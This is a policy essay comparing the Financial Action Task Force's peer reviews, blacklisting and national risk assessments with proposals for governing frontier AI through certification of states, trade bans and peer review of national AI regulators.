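The FATF has been slower to respond to humanitarian groups. In December 2022 the UN Security Council exempted humanitarian aid from its asset freezes, a rule that FATF members were then bound to follow. The FATF took until June 2026 to add the exemption to Recommendation 6, its standard on terrorism sanctions, according to Plenitude Consulting's *FATF Publishes Outcomes from June 2026 Plenary* (2026).

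The plenary agreed in October 2026 to introduce tailored assessments for low-capacity countries, so that these countries can prioritise the most useful reforms. The Tribune's account of the decision has no details of how the assessments will work. The idea is sensible but not new. In guidance published in 2008, the FATF advised such countries to carry out reforms in an order that suited local conditions, and acknowledged that its standards assume a more formal economy than many of them have. Eighteen years later, most of the grades in the poorest countries were still "low".

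Tailoring also conflicts with the FATF's long-held principle that all evaluations must be consistent. If assessors stopped asking Malawi for controls on a securities market it barely has, its grades would better reflect how well it handles its real risks, but a New York bank comparing Malawi with Singapore might not know that the two had been assessed against different requirements. If the FATF keeps the old grades and changes only the order of the reforms, the comparison stays simple, but Malawi will probably keep getting "low" grades for years.

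New priorities will keep adding to the work. RUSI's *FATF Has Declared War on Fraud* (2026) warns that the British presidency's campaign will succeed only if the countries where the fraud originates have the means to act. Richer members could pay for investigators as well as training, which would cover the annual costs that donors left to Barbados, Mauritius and Vanuatu.

The regional bodies have sometimes started from local needs instead. When Namibia's representative raised the problem of poaching, the secretariat of the Eastern and Southern Africa group began a project on how criminals pay for illegal wildlife products and launder the profits, which Namibia could reasonably expect to benefit from. But none of the FATF's recent reforms gives countries like Namibia a vote on the next standard, or requires the FATF to estimate its cost before adopting it.

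## Proposals to govern AI by standards, peer review and listing

Proposals to apply the FATF model to AI keep its reviews of states but need a different penalty. When the FATF lists a country, banks raise their prices or close accounts of their own accord. No comparable group of private firms would cut off a country because its AI regulator was weak, so governments would have to impose the penalty by law. The governments whose trade matters most are also home to most of the companies that need regulating.

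### Certifying states

The most detailed proposal is *International Governance of Civilian AI*, by Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023). They want a new International AI Organization to certify states instead of companies, an approach they call jurisdictional certification. To be certified, a state would have to put international safety standards into its law and show that it could enforce them. The scheme would exclude military AI, because they expect agreement on it to take longer.

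Trager and colleagues draw on the FATF and two UN agencies, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization. All three audit governments and leave governments to inspect firms. Like the FATF, the body they propose would judge results as well as laws, probably against a set of outcomes similar to the FATF's 11 Immediate Outcomes. They do not say what the outcomes would be, and measuring AI safety may be harder than listing the outcomes.

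The penalty comes from aviation, where ICAO publishes its findings on how well each state supervises its airlines but cannot ground a plane. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines if it finds the country falls short of ICAO's standards, and China and the European Union have related rules. A government that wants its national airline to fly to New York therefore has to meet at least some of the standards.

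Under one version of the AI standards, each state would have to require three kinds of licence:

- *Frontier models.* A developer would need a licence for any model whose training takes more than a set amount of computation, for example 10²⁴ operations. It would describe the project to the regulator in advance, and the developer or a third party would assess the dangers.
- *AI firms.* A company that trains large models would have to show that its systems are secure and that it has obeyed the rules in the past.
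- *Data centres.* An operator with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips could not rent them to unlicensed firms, and would report which customers were training frontier models.

The computation threshold would need regular updates, because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware.

Under the plan proposed by Trager and colleagues, national regulators would inspect AI companies, partly to protect trade secrets. Someone who learns how a leading company trains its models could pass the method to a rival state, and Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have learned nuclear secrets through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). International assessors would examine the regulator and have little need to see inside the company. They would then depend heavily on what the government chose to show them, as FATF assessors often do.

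A small state could ask the organisation to monitor its firms, though the state would still have to punish offenders itself. This would be an improvement on the FATF, which left Vanuatu to run a financial intelligence unit with one officer.

The new body would also be governed differently from the FATF. Trager and colleagues suggest a board with seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA guarantees seats to the ten states most advanced in atomic technology. Other states, technical experts and civil society groups would have seats too. The organisation could be an independent non-profit and, like the FATF, would not need a treaty.

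### Making enforcement a condition of the certificate

Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and would stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to those states. In support, Trager and colleagues cite Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties with trade provisions are much more likely to achieve their aims.

Governments usually have good reason to leave such bans to others. Suppose the group has 20 members and an outside state is home to a dangerous developer. Each member that imposes a ban loses $100 million a year in trade. Its ban also puts some pressure on the developer, which makes all 20 members safer, and each member values the added safety from each ban at $20 million. If all 20 impose the ban, each loses $100 million and gains $400 million. But any one member would be $80 million better off if it kept trading while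 the other 19 imposed the ban. Economists call this free-riding, and if every government does it, nobody imposes the ban.

Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of the certificate. It would work in four steps:

1. Before a state can get a certificate, it passes a law that bans the relevant trade with all uncertified states.
2. When the organisation withdraws or refuses a state's certificate, every member's ban applies to that state without a new vote.
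3. A member that wants to keep trading with the state has to repeal its law or stop enforcing it.
4. That member no longer meets the standard, so it can lose its own certificate, and with it its AI trade with all the other members.

The member in the example can still save $80 million by cheating. But if its AI trade with the rest of the group is worth $2 billion a year, cheating pays only if the chance of losing its certificate is below 4%. Governments normally have to act together to enforce rules, but here they would have to act together to change the rules if they wanted to avoid enforcement.

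Trager and colleagues say that a similar requirement has worked well in parts of maritime regulation. The FATF also has a limited version in Recommendation 19, which obliges countries to apply the measures the FATF calls for against countries on its black list.

The fourth step is the weak one, because someone has to decide whether to take away a member's certificate. If the members decide, they have the same reason to go easy on a large trading partner as they had to avoid imposing the ban. An independent staff could decide instead, but powerful governments may not agree to be bound by its decisions.

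The arrangement could also collapse if a large member left. Suppose a small member does 45% of its AI trade with the United States, 15% with Japan and 40% with the rest of the group. If the United States leaves and loses its certificate, the other members' laws require them to stop trading with it. The small member would lose 45% of its trade by staying and 55% by leaving, so it stays. If Japan then leaves, the small member would lose 60% by staying and only 40% by leaving, so it leaves too. Its exit makes membership less valuable to those that remain, which could lead more of them to leave.

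Trager and colleagues acknowledge this risk and think the departure of a few key markets might be enough to start such a cascade. The agreement would then fall back to a weaker version, in which members merely ask one another to pass such laws, or collapse. So the rule that keeps small members in the group also makes staying very expensive for them once a big member has left.

The bans would also have to comply with trade law. World Trade Organization rules allow restrictions that protect life, health or national security, but a panel may ask how important the aim is, how much the ban contributes to that aim, how badly the ban harms trade, and whether a milder measure would work. Trager and colleagues think that bans based on an agreed international standard would probably pass if they reduced the risk. A ban on all AI from a country because of one bad developer might fail the last test,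 since members could ban only that developer's products.

### If the organisation listed a state

Suppose a country has a company that trains frontier models in a data centre with 30,000 chips. The country's parliament has passed the required licensing law, but the regulator has four employees and has never refused a licence. On the FATF's scales, the country would get a good grade for its law and a "low" for its results.

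The assessors report this. The government gets a year to improve but does little, so the organisation withdraws the certificate. If the process took as long as a recent FATF grey-listing, the company could release several more models before Ruritania faced any penalty.

After that, a German carmaker that buys braking software from a Ruritanian supplier must find out which AI models the supplier used in writing it. If the supplier used the local company's models, it must switch to a model from a certified state or lose the contract. Ruritania can no longer buy chips from members, though the 30,000 it already has keep working.

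The table compares two cases, again with invented figures. In the first, all of Ruritania's main markets belong to the group. In the second, the United States stays out, buys half of the affected exports, and sells Ruritania all the chips it wants. Both cases use the same decision rule as for FATF listings, which is that a government reforms if its expected loss is greater than the net cost of reform.

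| | All main markets in the group | United States outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost exports | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Cost of the chip ban | $1 billion | $0 |
| **Total loss without a certificate** | **$3 billion** | **$1 billion** |
| **Expected loss (80% chance of losing it)** | **$2.4 billion** | **$0.8 billion** |
| Net cost of regulating the developer | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Decision | Regulate | Refuse |

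The example assumes that members can enforce both bans. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods, and a customs officer cannot tell from a program which model wrote it. Sellers of certified timber have a similar problem, because certified planks look like any others. The Forest Stewardship Council deals with it by certifying every firm that handles the wood, from the forest to the shop. An equivalent for AI would require records of which models each supplier had used.

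These records would cost money, and a cautious carmaker might drop all its Ruritanian suppliers to avoid checking them. This form of de-risking would increase the pressure on Ruritania's government, but much of the harm would fall on firms that had never used the developer's models.

### Three looser proposals

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar body but leaves more of its design open. Trager is also a co-author, and others worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The proposed Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states adopt them, and possibly monitor compliance. In the least intrusive form of monitoring, states would report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. FATF-style audits of governments would be somewhat more intrusive, and visits to large data centres by international inspectors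 would be the most intrusive. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as monitoring gets more intrusive.

They suggest several ways to get states to join, including access to advanced AI or computing power, help with the cost of implementing the standards, and import restrictions on those that stay out. They also say that many states outside the FATF adopt its standards because they think doing so is in their own interest. That is partly true, but several governments acted only after the FATF had blacklisted them.

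In *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, Shankar draws a different lesson, about how a small group can grow. The article was written for the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit whose members include Amazon Web Services. The FATF began with the G7 and now includes China. The G7 also launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, and published principles and a code of conduct for organisations that October. Shankar compares the new national AI safety institutes, which test models, to the financial intelligence units that put the FATF's standards into practice, and also recommends regional bodies.

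The FATF grew slowly, however. China joined in 2007, 18 years after the founding summit, and AI governance may need to develop faster. The Hiroshima code also applies to companies, so the G7 would have to agree on duties for governments before it could review their compliance. Shankar accepts that the FATF's lists do not transfer easily to AI. Countries might restrict a risky state's access to advanced AI or cloud computing, but the G7 would first need to agree much more closely on AI policy and data protection.

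Shlomit Wagman, who used to chair the FATF's risk group and ran Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues for the FATF as a model for governing AI. She has since founded a company called Integria AI. In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026) thinks banks are a good comparison for AI companies, because they compete fiercely across borders and none of them can contain financial crime alone. She rejects the popular comparison with nuclear arms control because nuclear weapons came from state programmes with identifiable sites and tests that others could verify, while private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure all over the world.

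Wagman proposes that expert panels assess companies as well as states. The FATF does not assess companies. The panels would judge real-world outcomes rather than compliance with detailed technical rules, which would be obsolete within months. They would include people from the private sector, who may know more about AI than most officials. But these assessors might be judging their employers' competitors, or might go easy on a company whose staff will soon assess their own employer.

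She says that the FATF changed behaviour "at scale". The evidence for this is much stronger for governments than for launderers. Trager and colleagues also cite the rise in compliance with the Recommendations as a success, but note that the effect on laundering is hard to assess.

| Model | Who is reviewed | By whom | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATF | States | Officials from other states, then the plenary | Public listing, to which banks and investors react |
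| Trager and colleagues | States | A new international organisation | Members ban AI imports from the state and chip exports to it |
| Ho and colleagues | States, and possibly data centres | A new international organisation | Possibly import restrictions or loss of access to AI and computing power |
| Shankar | States, if the G7 copies the FATF's reviews | Not specified | Possibly limits on access to advanced AI or cloud services |
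| Wagman | States and companies | Panels of public- and private-sector experts | Loss of market access, with costs that rise over time |

### The founders would have to discipline themselves

The FATF could use its first blacklist against non-member countries, but an AI body would have to start with harder cases because the companies with the strongest models are American and Chinese.

The Trump administration has rejected global governance of AI. Its AI Action Plan supports cooperation between like-minded countries, but says too many such efforts have promoted burdensome regulations or come under the influence of Chinese companies, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*. In September 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand". In IPS Journal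 the following month, a former OECD chief of staff cited this as a reason to give a new AI body its own technical experts.

On 21 September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal by 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain capability levels.

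Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed the call at its launch. It adds that the call is not binding and does not create an agency. Of the seven countries whose leaders founded the FATF, only Canada and Germany signed.

The two organisers had the IAEA in mind, not the FATF. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb also preferred something like the IAEA within the UN, but was open to other options so that nobody would reject the idea just because the UN was involved. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which relays Politico's reporting, says that Støre also hoped the G7 and G20 would take up the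 issue, because they are more focused than the UN. Work through either group would more closely resemble how the FATF began.

Britain and France have since moved in this direction. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron convened an online meeting where governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, backed independent evaluations and better reporting of incidents. The French announcement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, took part and plans to make AI a priority of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could monitor models in different ways, which would make it harder to grade states against a single standard.

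A new body would also lack people to run it. The essay in IPS Journal says that the Basel Committee, which sets banking standards, works because its members send officials who do roughly the same job. Few countries have an AI ministry, and the essay says that none of these ministries can investigate or punish companies. The FATF was able to recruit its first delegates and assessors from existing finance ministries and bank supervisors.

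### Whether a small group could start

Trager and colleagues recommend that governments pursue a broad agreement and, in parallel, consider starting with a small group. A few allies could agree faster and would share sensitive information more readily. Their group would also put some pressure on states in the wider talks, because those that blocked a broad agreement would face the group's trade rules as outsiders. Ho and colleagues agree that urgent risks may need a smaller group at first, but warn that this may make it harder to bring in other countries later.

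The FATF is a good precedent for starting small and moving quickly, but its founders included the United States and most other big financial centres, so other countries could not easily do without them. The September signatories have much less to withhold, although the Netherlands makes essential chip-making machines. If they banned American AI, their own companies would lose tools that many now use every day. A small group would need at least one of the two leading AI powers before trade bans could put much pressure on other countries.

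Trager and colleagues try to make the scheme acceptable to those powers by reserving seats for them and keeping foreign inspectors out of their companies. They also argue that the permanent members of the Security Council, including the United States and China, share an interest in preventing global catastrophes and keeping smaller actors from using AI to threaten them. Stubb likewise told Politico that guardrails would be in both countries' interest. Wagman considers an understanding between the two countries essential, with a wider coalition such as the G20 to keep up the pressure.

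This is the proposers' best reply, and there is some sign of such an understanding. According to IPS Journal, the two countries are reportedly working on an emergency mechanism for AI. But a government can want controls on other countries' AI and still resist them at home, as the United States does on company ownership.

Trager and colleagues and the IPS Journal essay both answer the complaint that international bodies take too long to set up. In 1944, governments from 52 countries took about a month to negotiate the convention that created ICAO. Governments also quickly set up the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the FATF in 1989. Such speed is possible when the leading powers want an agreement. The United States helped to launch all three bodies, and its opposition is now the main obstacle to a similar body for AI.

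Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, objects that a global agreement would take years, during which companies could carry on as before. He wants the European Union and the United States to enforce their existing laws, with prison for executives or fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He is right that governments don't have to wait for a new organisation, but they can enforce their laws and negotiate an agreement at the same time. A state would need a working regulator to pass a peer review anyway.

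A group without the United States or China could still agree on standards, review its own members and publish the results without imposing trade penalties. Britain could propose this to the G20 in 2027. The FATF worked in much the same way for its first ten years, but the drug money it tracked changed far more slowly than AI does.

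## National risk assessments and risk-based rules, in finance and in AI

A common standard for AI would have to suit both countries that build frontier models and countries that only use them, just as the FATF's standards have to suit places as different as Singapore and Malawi. Under the FATF's Recommendation 1, each country should therefore assess its own risks of money laundering and terrorist financing, and apply stronger controls where the risk is higher and lighter ones where it is lower. This is known as the risk-based approach.

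### From a national ranking to a bank customer

The FATF divides risk into threats, vulnerabilities and consequences. Threats are the people and activities that could do harm, such as a drug gang with cash to launder. Vulnerabilities are the weaknesses they can exploit, such as company registers that nobody verifies. Consequences are the harm that follows. The FATF lets countries leave consequences out of their assessments because the harm is hard to measure.

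A government usually asks police, supervisors and other officials to judge money-laundering risks, then ranks sectors such as banks, casinos and estate agents. It can send more inspectors to the riskiest sectors and allow simpler checks in the safest. Most countries write up the result as a national risk assessment (NRA). The FATF's *Money Laundering National Risk Assessment Toolkit* notes that the standards "do not require an NRA per se", though countries must show that they understand their risks.

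Banks then sort their customers in a similar way. The FATF's *Risk-Based Approach for the Banking Sector* (2014) calls for enhanced measures where risks are higher and allows simpler ones where risks are lower. Suppose a retired teacher opens a savings account for her pension. The bank rates her low-risk, checks her identity, and reviews her file again only if its software flags something unusual.

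On the same day, a trading company applies for an account. A trust in another country owns its shares, and the company expects to receive several million dollars from firms the bank has never heard of. The bank rates the company high-risk. It finds out who is behind the trust, asks for contracts that explain the payments, gets a senior manager's approval and reviews the account every year. If the rules made the bank spend an hour on each customer, it would waste most of the hour it spent on the teacher and learn too little about the company.

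### What Ferwerda and Reuter found

The approach only works if governments rank their risks reasonably well. *National Assessments of Money Laundering Risks* (Ferwerda and Reuter, 2022) compared the concepts, data, methods and outputs of 11 assessments that eight countries had published before 2020. The countries, which ought to be among the best at assessing these risks, were Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The study also drew on interviews with people who had worked on five of the assessments.

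The peer-reviewed study *National assessments of money laundering risks* (2024) found serious faults in every national risk assessment it examined and concluded that no country showed "more than minimal competence at risk assessment".

Some of the faults were conceptual. Canada used "threat" to mean a person or group, while Singapore used it to mean particular crimes. Most of the countries also estimated threats for the nation as a whole but vulnerabilities for each sector. A national threat estimate is the same for every sector, so the long chapters on drugs and fraud had no effect on how the sectors ranked. Switzerland's threat analysis was the only one that affected sector ratings, through a formula that Ferwerda and Reuter consider debatable.

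Countries also did not agree on what "high risk" meant. Canada gave that label to 16 of 27 sectors and products, and the United Kingdom to three of 12. These figures don't show that Canada was more exposed, because neither country defined the term and Canada rated its risks before accounting for any controls.

Governments also misread their data, especially banks' reports of suspicious transactions. Ferwerda and Reuter imagine that half of Canada's reports concern money from the United States, which makes the United States look risky. But if three-quarters of all transactions come from there, money from the United States is less suspicious than the rest. If banks handled a million transactions and reported 1,000, for example, they would have reported one in 1,500 of the American transactions and one in 500 of the others.

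The United States had a potentially very useful file of 5,000 closed laundering cases, but its published assessment used them only for anecdotes. Closed cases are also biased towards what the police chose to investigate. Only the British assessment acknowledged this problem. It noted that investigators knew most about cash because they had concentrated on it for years.

Four countries relied mainly on expert opinion, and they handled disagreement differently. Italy told its experts to reach a consensus, Canadian officials listened to the arguments and picked a side, and the Dutch took the average. Some research supports averaging, since discussion can let a forceful or senior person dominate. But the Dutch also asked experts to pick the ten threats with the greatest potential impact and then score them for impact, so they counted impact twice. Outsiders can see this mistake because the Netherlands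 was the only country to describe its method fully.

Ferwerda and Reuter suspect that some governments did their risk assessments only to meet a requirement before their mutual evaluations. One official told them that none of the agencies involved in his country's assessment had commented on it after publication. Six of the eight countries had been evaluated by 2019, and all six had received high marks for their assessments.

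A kinder explanation is that nobody had done this task well before. The work at least brought together agencies that rarely shared what they knew, and the eight countries may have improved since. In August 2025 the FATF updated its guidance and issued its toolkit, which is meant to help countries find gaps in their data.

### Why banks check too much

A bank can show its supervisor that it followed a detailed rule, but if it used its own judgment, it may have to defend that judgment after the supervisor has learned which customer was laundering money.

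Suppose a bank has 50,000 customers like the teacher, and simpler checks would save it $10 a year on each, or $500,000. It estimates a 3% chance each year that one of them will turn out to be a launderer and that its supervisor will then reject the low rating and fine it $20 million. The expected fine is $600,000 a year, which is more than the saving, so the bank will run full checks on all of them even if it is confident in its ratings. In its 2025 wording on proportionality, the FATF asks supervisors to prevent such "overcompliance", but the bank still has to guess how its own supervisor will react.

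The same incentives can make a bank check too little. Ferwerda and Reuter point out that laundering does not harm the bank, which may even profit from it. The bank stands to lose only if it gets caught. It may therefore pester the teacher for documents while asking few questions of a trading company that pays large fees.

AI developers have somewhat better incentives, because a disaster could hurt them along with everyone else. But a developer that releases a model early gets most of the profit and would bear only a small part of the harm, so it also needs a supervisor who can challenge its ratings.

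### Two ways of sorting AI risks

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets many of the risk categories in the law itself. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and lists others as high-risk, including software that screens job applicants or marks exams. Developers must make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot, and most other uses carry no special duties. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must then test it for dangers and report serious incidents.

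A company can usually tell in advance which category it is in, so it has less reason to fear that a regulator will later dispute its judgment. But the categories are crude. A program that screens applicants for one small firm is in the same category as one that screens millions. The European Commission can update the high-risk list and the computation threshold without new legislation, but only within limits, and the European Parliament and the member states can object.

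Several leading developers sort risks by what a model can do. They decide in advance which capabilities would be dangerous, such as helping someone without training to make a biological weapon, and promise stronger safeguards if tests show that a model has such a capability. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model at the "high" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "critical" level also needs them during development.

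Capability thresholds can follow the technology more closely than a list of uses can, but the company normally sets its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and can rewrite the policy. A bank assesses its own risks too, but its supervisor can reject the result. Capability tests also measure only part of the risk. A developer can test whether its model gives useful advice on growing a virus, but the police know more about who might want that advice, and health officials know how well hospitals would cope with an outbreak.

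### What a national AI risk assessment would contain

A national assessment could put this knowledge together. Ferwerda and Reuter advise governments to begin with the decision that an assessment should inform. The Dutch lumped banks together with insurers and other financial firms that had different regulators, so no regulator could easily use the result. An AI assessment could avoid this by naming, for each risk, an authority able to act on it. Three entries might look like this:

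| | Voice-cloning fraud | Attacks on hospital networks | Help with biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Fraud gangs | Criminal and state hackers | Small groups without expert training |
| Vulnerability | Banks that accept a voice as proof of identity | Old software and few security staff | Models that give laboratory advice, and suppliers that don't screen DNA orders |
| Consequences | Frequent losses, mostly small | Cancelled operations and possibly deaths | Very rare, but could kill millions |
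| Main evidence | Police and bank records | Incident reports and security tests | Capability tests and expert opinion |
| Who can act | Financial regulator | Health ministry | AI and biosecurity regulators |

Each entry would also need a rating, a statement of how confident the experts were, and the duties that follow from the rating. The government should record its method too. The team behind Canada's second assessment couldn't tell Ferwerda and Reuter how the first one had worked, because the people responsible for it had left the department.

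In the World Bank's workshops on money laundering, experts have to pitch their country to an imaginary criminal and recommend the best ways to launder money there. This has often produced more realistic answers than filling in the Bank's spreadsheets. AI and security specialists could run a similar exercise by planning an attack on a hospital and noting where an AI model would help.

Britain and the United States have each tried part of this approach. In October 2023 the British government published an assessment of the safety and security risks of generative AI up to 2025. It judged that digital risks such as cybercrime and hacking were the most likely and would have the highest impact, ahead of political and physical risks. The assessment was a forecast, and the government attached no duties to the ranking.

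The American effort was closer to the FATF's model. An executive order issued the same month required federal agencies to assess the risks of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water. In December 2024 Congress's audit office reported that none of these assessments had measured both how much harm an event could do and how likely it was. Without both measurements, the agencies could not properly match safeguards to risks. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

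### Adapting quickly, in theory

The best argument for using this method in AI is that governments can change their rules without renegotiating the international standard. If cloned voices became much more convincing, a government could rank fraud as a higher risk and order banks to stop accepting a voice as proof of identity. The standard could stay the same because it would only require countries to match their controls to their risks. Countries could also try different approaches and copy those that work.

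In finance, governments have been slow to use this freedom. The FATF first allowed banks to vary their checks by risk in 2003 and made the approach mandatory in 2012. Ferwerda and Reuter found only one published national assessment from before 2013, which New Zealand produced in 2010. Britain took two years to produce its second assessment. An AI assessment would have to be short enough to redo whenever a model showed a dangerous new capability.

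### Rare catastrophes and risks from abroad

The main argument against using the method for AI is that there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the risk of one. Money laundering is hard to count, but it happens many times a day, so Ferwerda and Reuter suggest measuring each sector's risk as the number of laundering events a year multiplied by the average sum. They assume that harm grows with the amount laundered. This measure could work fairly well for AI-enabled fraud, but not for an event that has never happened.

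Suppose AI-enabled fraud costs a country $1 billion a year, and an AI catastrophe would cost it $1 trillion. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year, the expected loss is $10 billion a year, ten times the loss from fraud, but if the chance is 0.01%, the expected loss is $100 million, a tenth of the loss from fraud. The government can't tell from experience which figure is right, because even if the chance were 10% a year, five years would more likely than not pass without a catastrophe. Its ranking of the two risks would therefore depend almost entirely on which experts it asked.

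Nuclear engineers deal with a similar problem by breaking a possible accident into steps and testing each one. Terrorism analysts separate the chance that someone attempts an attack from the chance that it succeeds. Ferwerda and Reuter say the FATF seems to have borrowed its ideas of threat and vulnerability from these analysts, and they think the ideas suit terrorism better than money laundering. The ideas may also suit the deliberate misuse of AI, since police intelligence can help estimate the chance of an attempt and capability tests can help estimate the chance that it succeeds. They are less helpful when a model does harm that nobody intended, because there is no attacker to study.

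The second objection is that one country's risk can come from another. Ferwerda and Reuter argue that tighter controls in one country can push laundering into others. If Luxembourg tightens its controls, for example, launderers may move to Switzerland. The assessments Ferwerda and Reuter studied counted dirty money coming into a country but ignored money leaving to be laundered elsewhere.

This would be a bigger problem for AI. Criminals in any country can download a publicly released model and use it against victims anywhere. Malawi could rate AI-enabled fraud as a serious risk, but it has no power to make an American developer test its models. The developer's own government could honestly rate the same risk as low if most of the victims lived abroad, and would then have little reason to regulate the developer.

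A standard for AI would therefore need some duties that no national assessment could relax, such as testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities before its release. The FATF already has a few such rules. For example, banks must make extra checks on foreign correspondent accounts even if they consider the risk low. Governments could still use their own rankings for more common harms, such as fraud or biased hiring software, where they can collect enough cases to check those rankings.

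## Whether peer reviewers could judge a country's AI oversight

If every country with frontier developers had to make them test models before release, somebody would have to check that each country's regulator enforced the rule. Officials from other countries could do this, much as FATF assessors review financial supervisors. They could probably judge a regulator's legal powers well, but would find it much harder to tell whether the regulator catches dangerous models.

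### A worked evaluation

Suppose a country has three frontier developers and an AI regulator with 60 staff. The reviewers begin with a technical question: may the regulator stop an unsafe release? They break it into five criteria, as the FATF does with its Recommendations:

- Developers must send the regulator their safety tests before they release a frontier model.
- The regulator can run its own tests.
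- It can delay or forbid a release without first going to court.
- It can make a developer withdraw a model that is already in use.
- It can impose fines large enough to deter a rich company.

The law meets the first four criteria but caps fines at $1 million. Because the regulator can block a release, the reviewers treat the low cap as a minor shortcoming and grade the law "largely compliant".

The reviewers then ask whether the regulator has found and corrected dangerous models. Over three years the developers released 20 models. The regulator read the developers' test results for all 20, ran its own tests on eight, and made developers fix serious flaws in four before release, but blocked none. Outside researchers later found serious flaws in three of the 16 models that the regulator had let through unchanged.

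The regulator therefore caught four of the seven models known to have been dangerous. The true share is probably lower, because the seven exclude any dangerous models that everyone missed. The reviewers could reasonably grade this "moderate" and ask for major improvements, such as having the regulator test every frontier model itself.

| | Technical question | Outcome question |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Statutes, regulations and court rulings | Test results, letters to developers, incident reports |
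| Who holds it | Mostly public | The regulator and the developers, mostly in confidence |
| Finding | Four of five criteria met | Four dangerous models corrected, at least three missed |
| Grade | Largely compliant | Moderate |

The second grade depends heavily on what outside researchers happened to find. The same regulator would have had a perfect record if nobody had looked. Counting interventions would not fix this, because a regulator that never intervenes may be lax or may have careful developers to supervise. Counting them would also reward regulators for blocking harmless models.

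Reviewers could get better evidence by asking an independent laboratory to retest models that the regulator had cleared, but the laboratory would need to retest many of them. If three of the 13 models with no known problem were dangerous, a laboratory that retested five at random would miss all three about 20% of the time, even with a perfect test. It would have to retest eight to reduce that chance to below 5%.

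Reviewers could also copy the shell-company experiments. A developer could secretly agree to submit a model with a planted flaw, and the reviewers would see whether the regulator found it. This would test the regulator directly, although the result for one flaw would be weak evidence of how the regulator would handle a different one.

### Scoring countries from public documents

The closest thing to such a review so far is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance led it with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who also worked on the certification proposal by Trager and colleagues. Their team answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each of 24 countries, including the United States and China. They grouped the answers into 22 indicators and placed each country in one of five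 tiers on each indicator, from S at the top to D.

The scheme separates law from practice much as the worked example does. One question is whether a country has arrangements for suspending or withdrawing an AI system. Another is whether an authority has suspended, withdrawn or restricted one since 2024. A country needs a yes to both to reach either of the top two tiers for deployment controls, and only five countries reached those tiers.

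| Indicator | Countries in the top two tiers, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Writing and updating standards | 16 |
| Monitoring risks | 16 |
| Taking part in international bodies | 14 |
| Safety research | 11 |
| Disclosure and transparency reports | 10 |
| Incident reporting | 6 |
| Deployment controls | 5 |

Governments seem better at writing standards and attending meetings than at intervening. But the scores can be misleading about individual countries. The scheme counts decisions by data-protection and consumer authorities, so a country with a filing rule could apparently reach the second tier by suspending a chatbot over privacy, without testing any model for dangerous capabilities. The regulator in the worked example made developers fix four dangerous models but never suspended one, so it might well rank lower.

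The team used only public information, so a regulator that privately persuades a developer to fix a model gets no credit. The team warned that failing to find evidence of an arrangement does not mean that none exists. Its members came from Chinese institutions and the conference itself, contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, and the Chinese government was among those assessed. The team published no overall scores or rankings, which makes the report less contentious but also less useful for putting pressure on a government.

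### What companies say about themselves

Reviewers would also want to know what developers do. The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct has had a reporting system since February 2025, and it received 25 reports in its first round, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. A revised version followed in May 2026, and more than 50 organisations pledged to use it (OECD, 2026). They include Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but also the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school.

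Under the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework, organisations describe how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers in full. OECD staff check that an organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. They "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. An organisation can lose its listing if its report is found to be inaccurate, but because staff don't verify the content, this probably depends on a journalist, a rival or a former employee exposing the inaccuracy.

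The framework does not assess governments, but its reports could help peer reviewers. They could pick a developer's claim and ask the national regulator what it had done to verify that claim. If the regulator had never checked, that would be good evidence of weak supervision.

### Unsettled measurements

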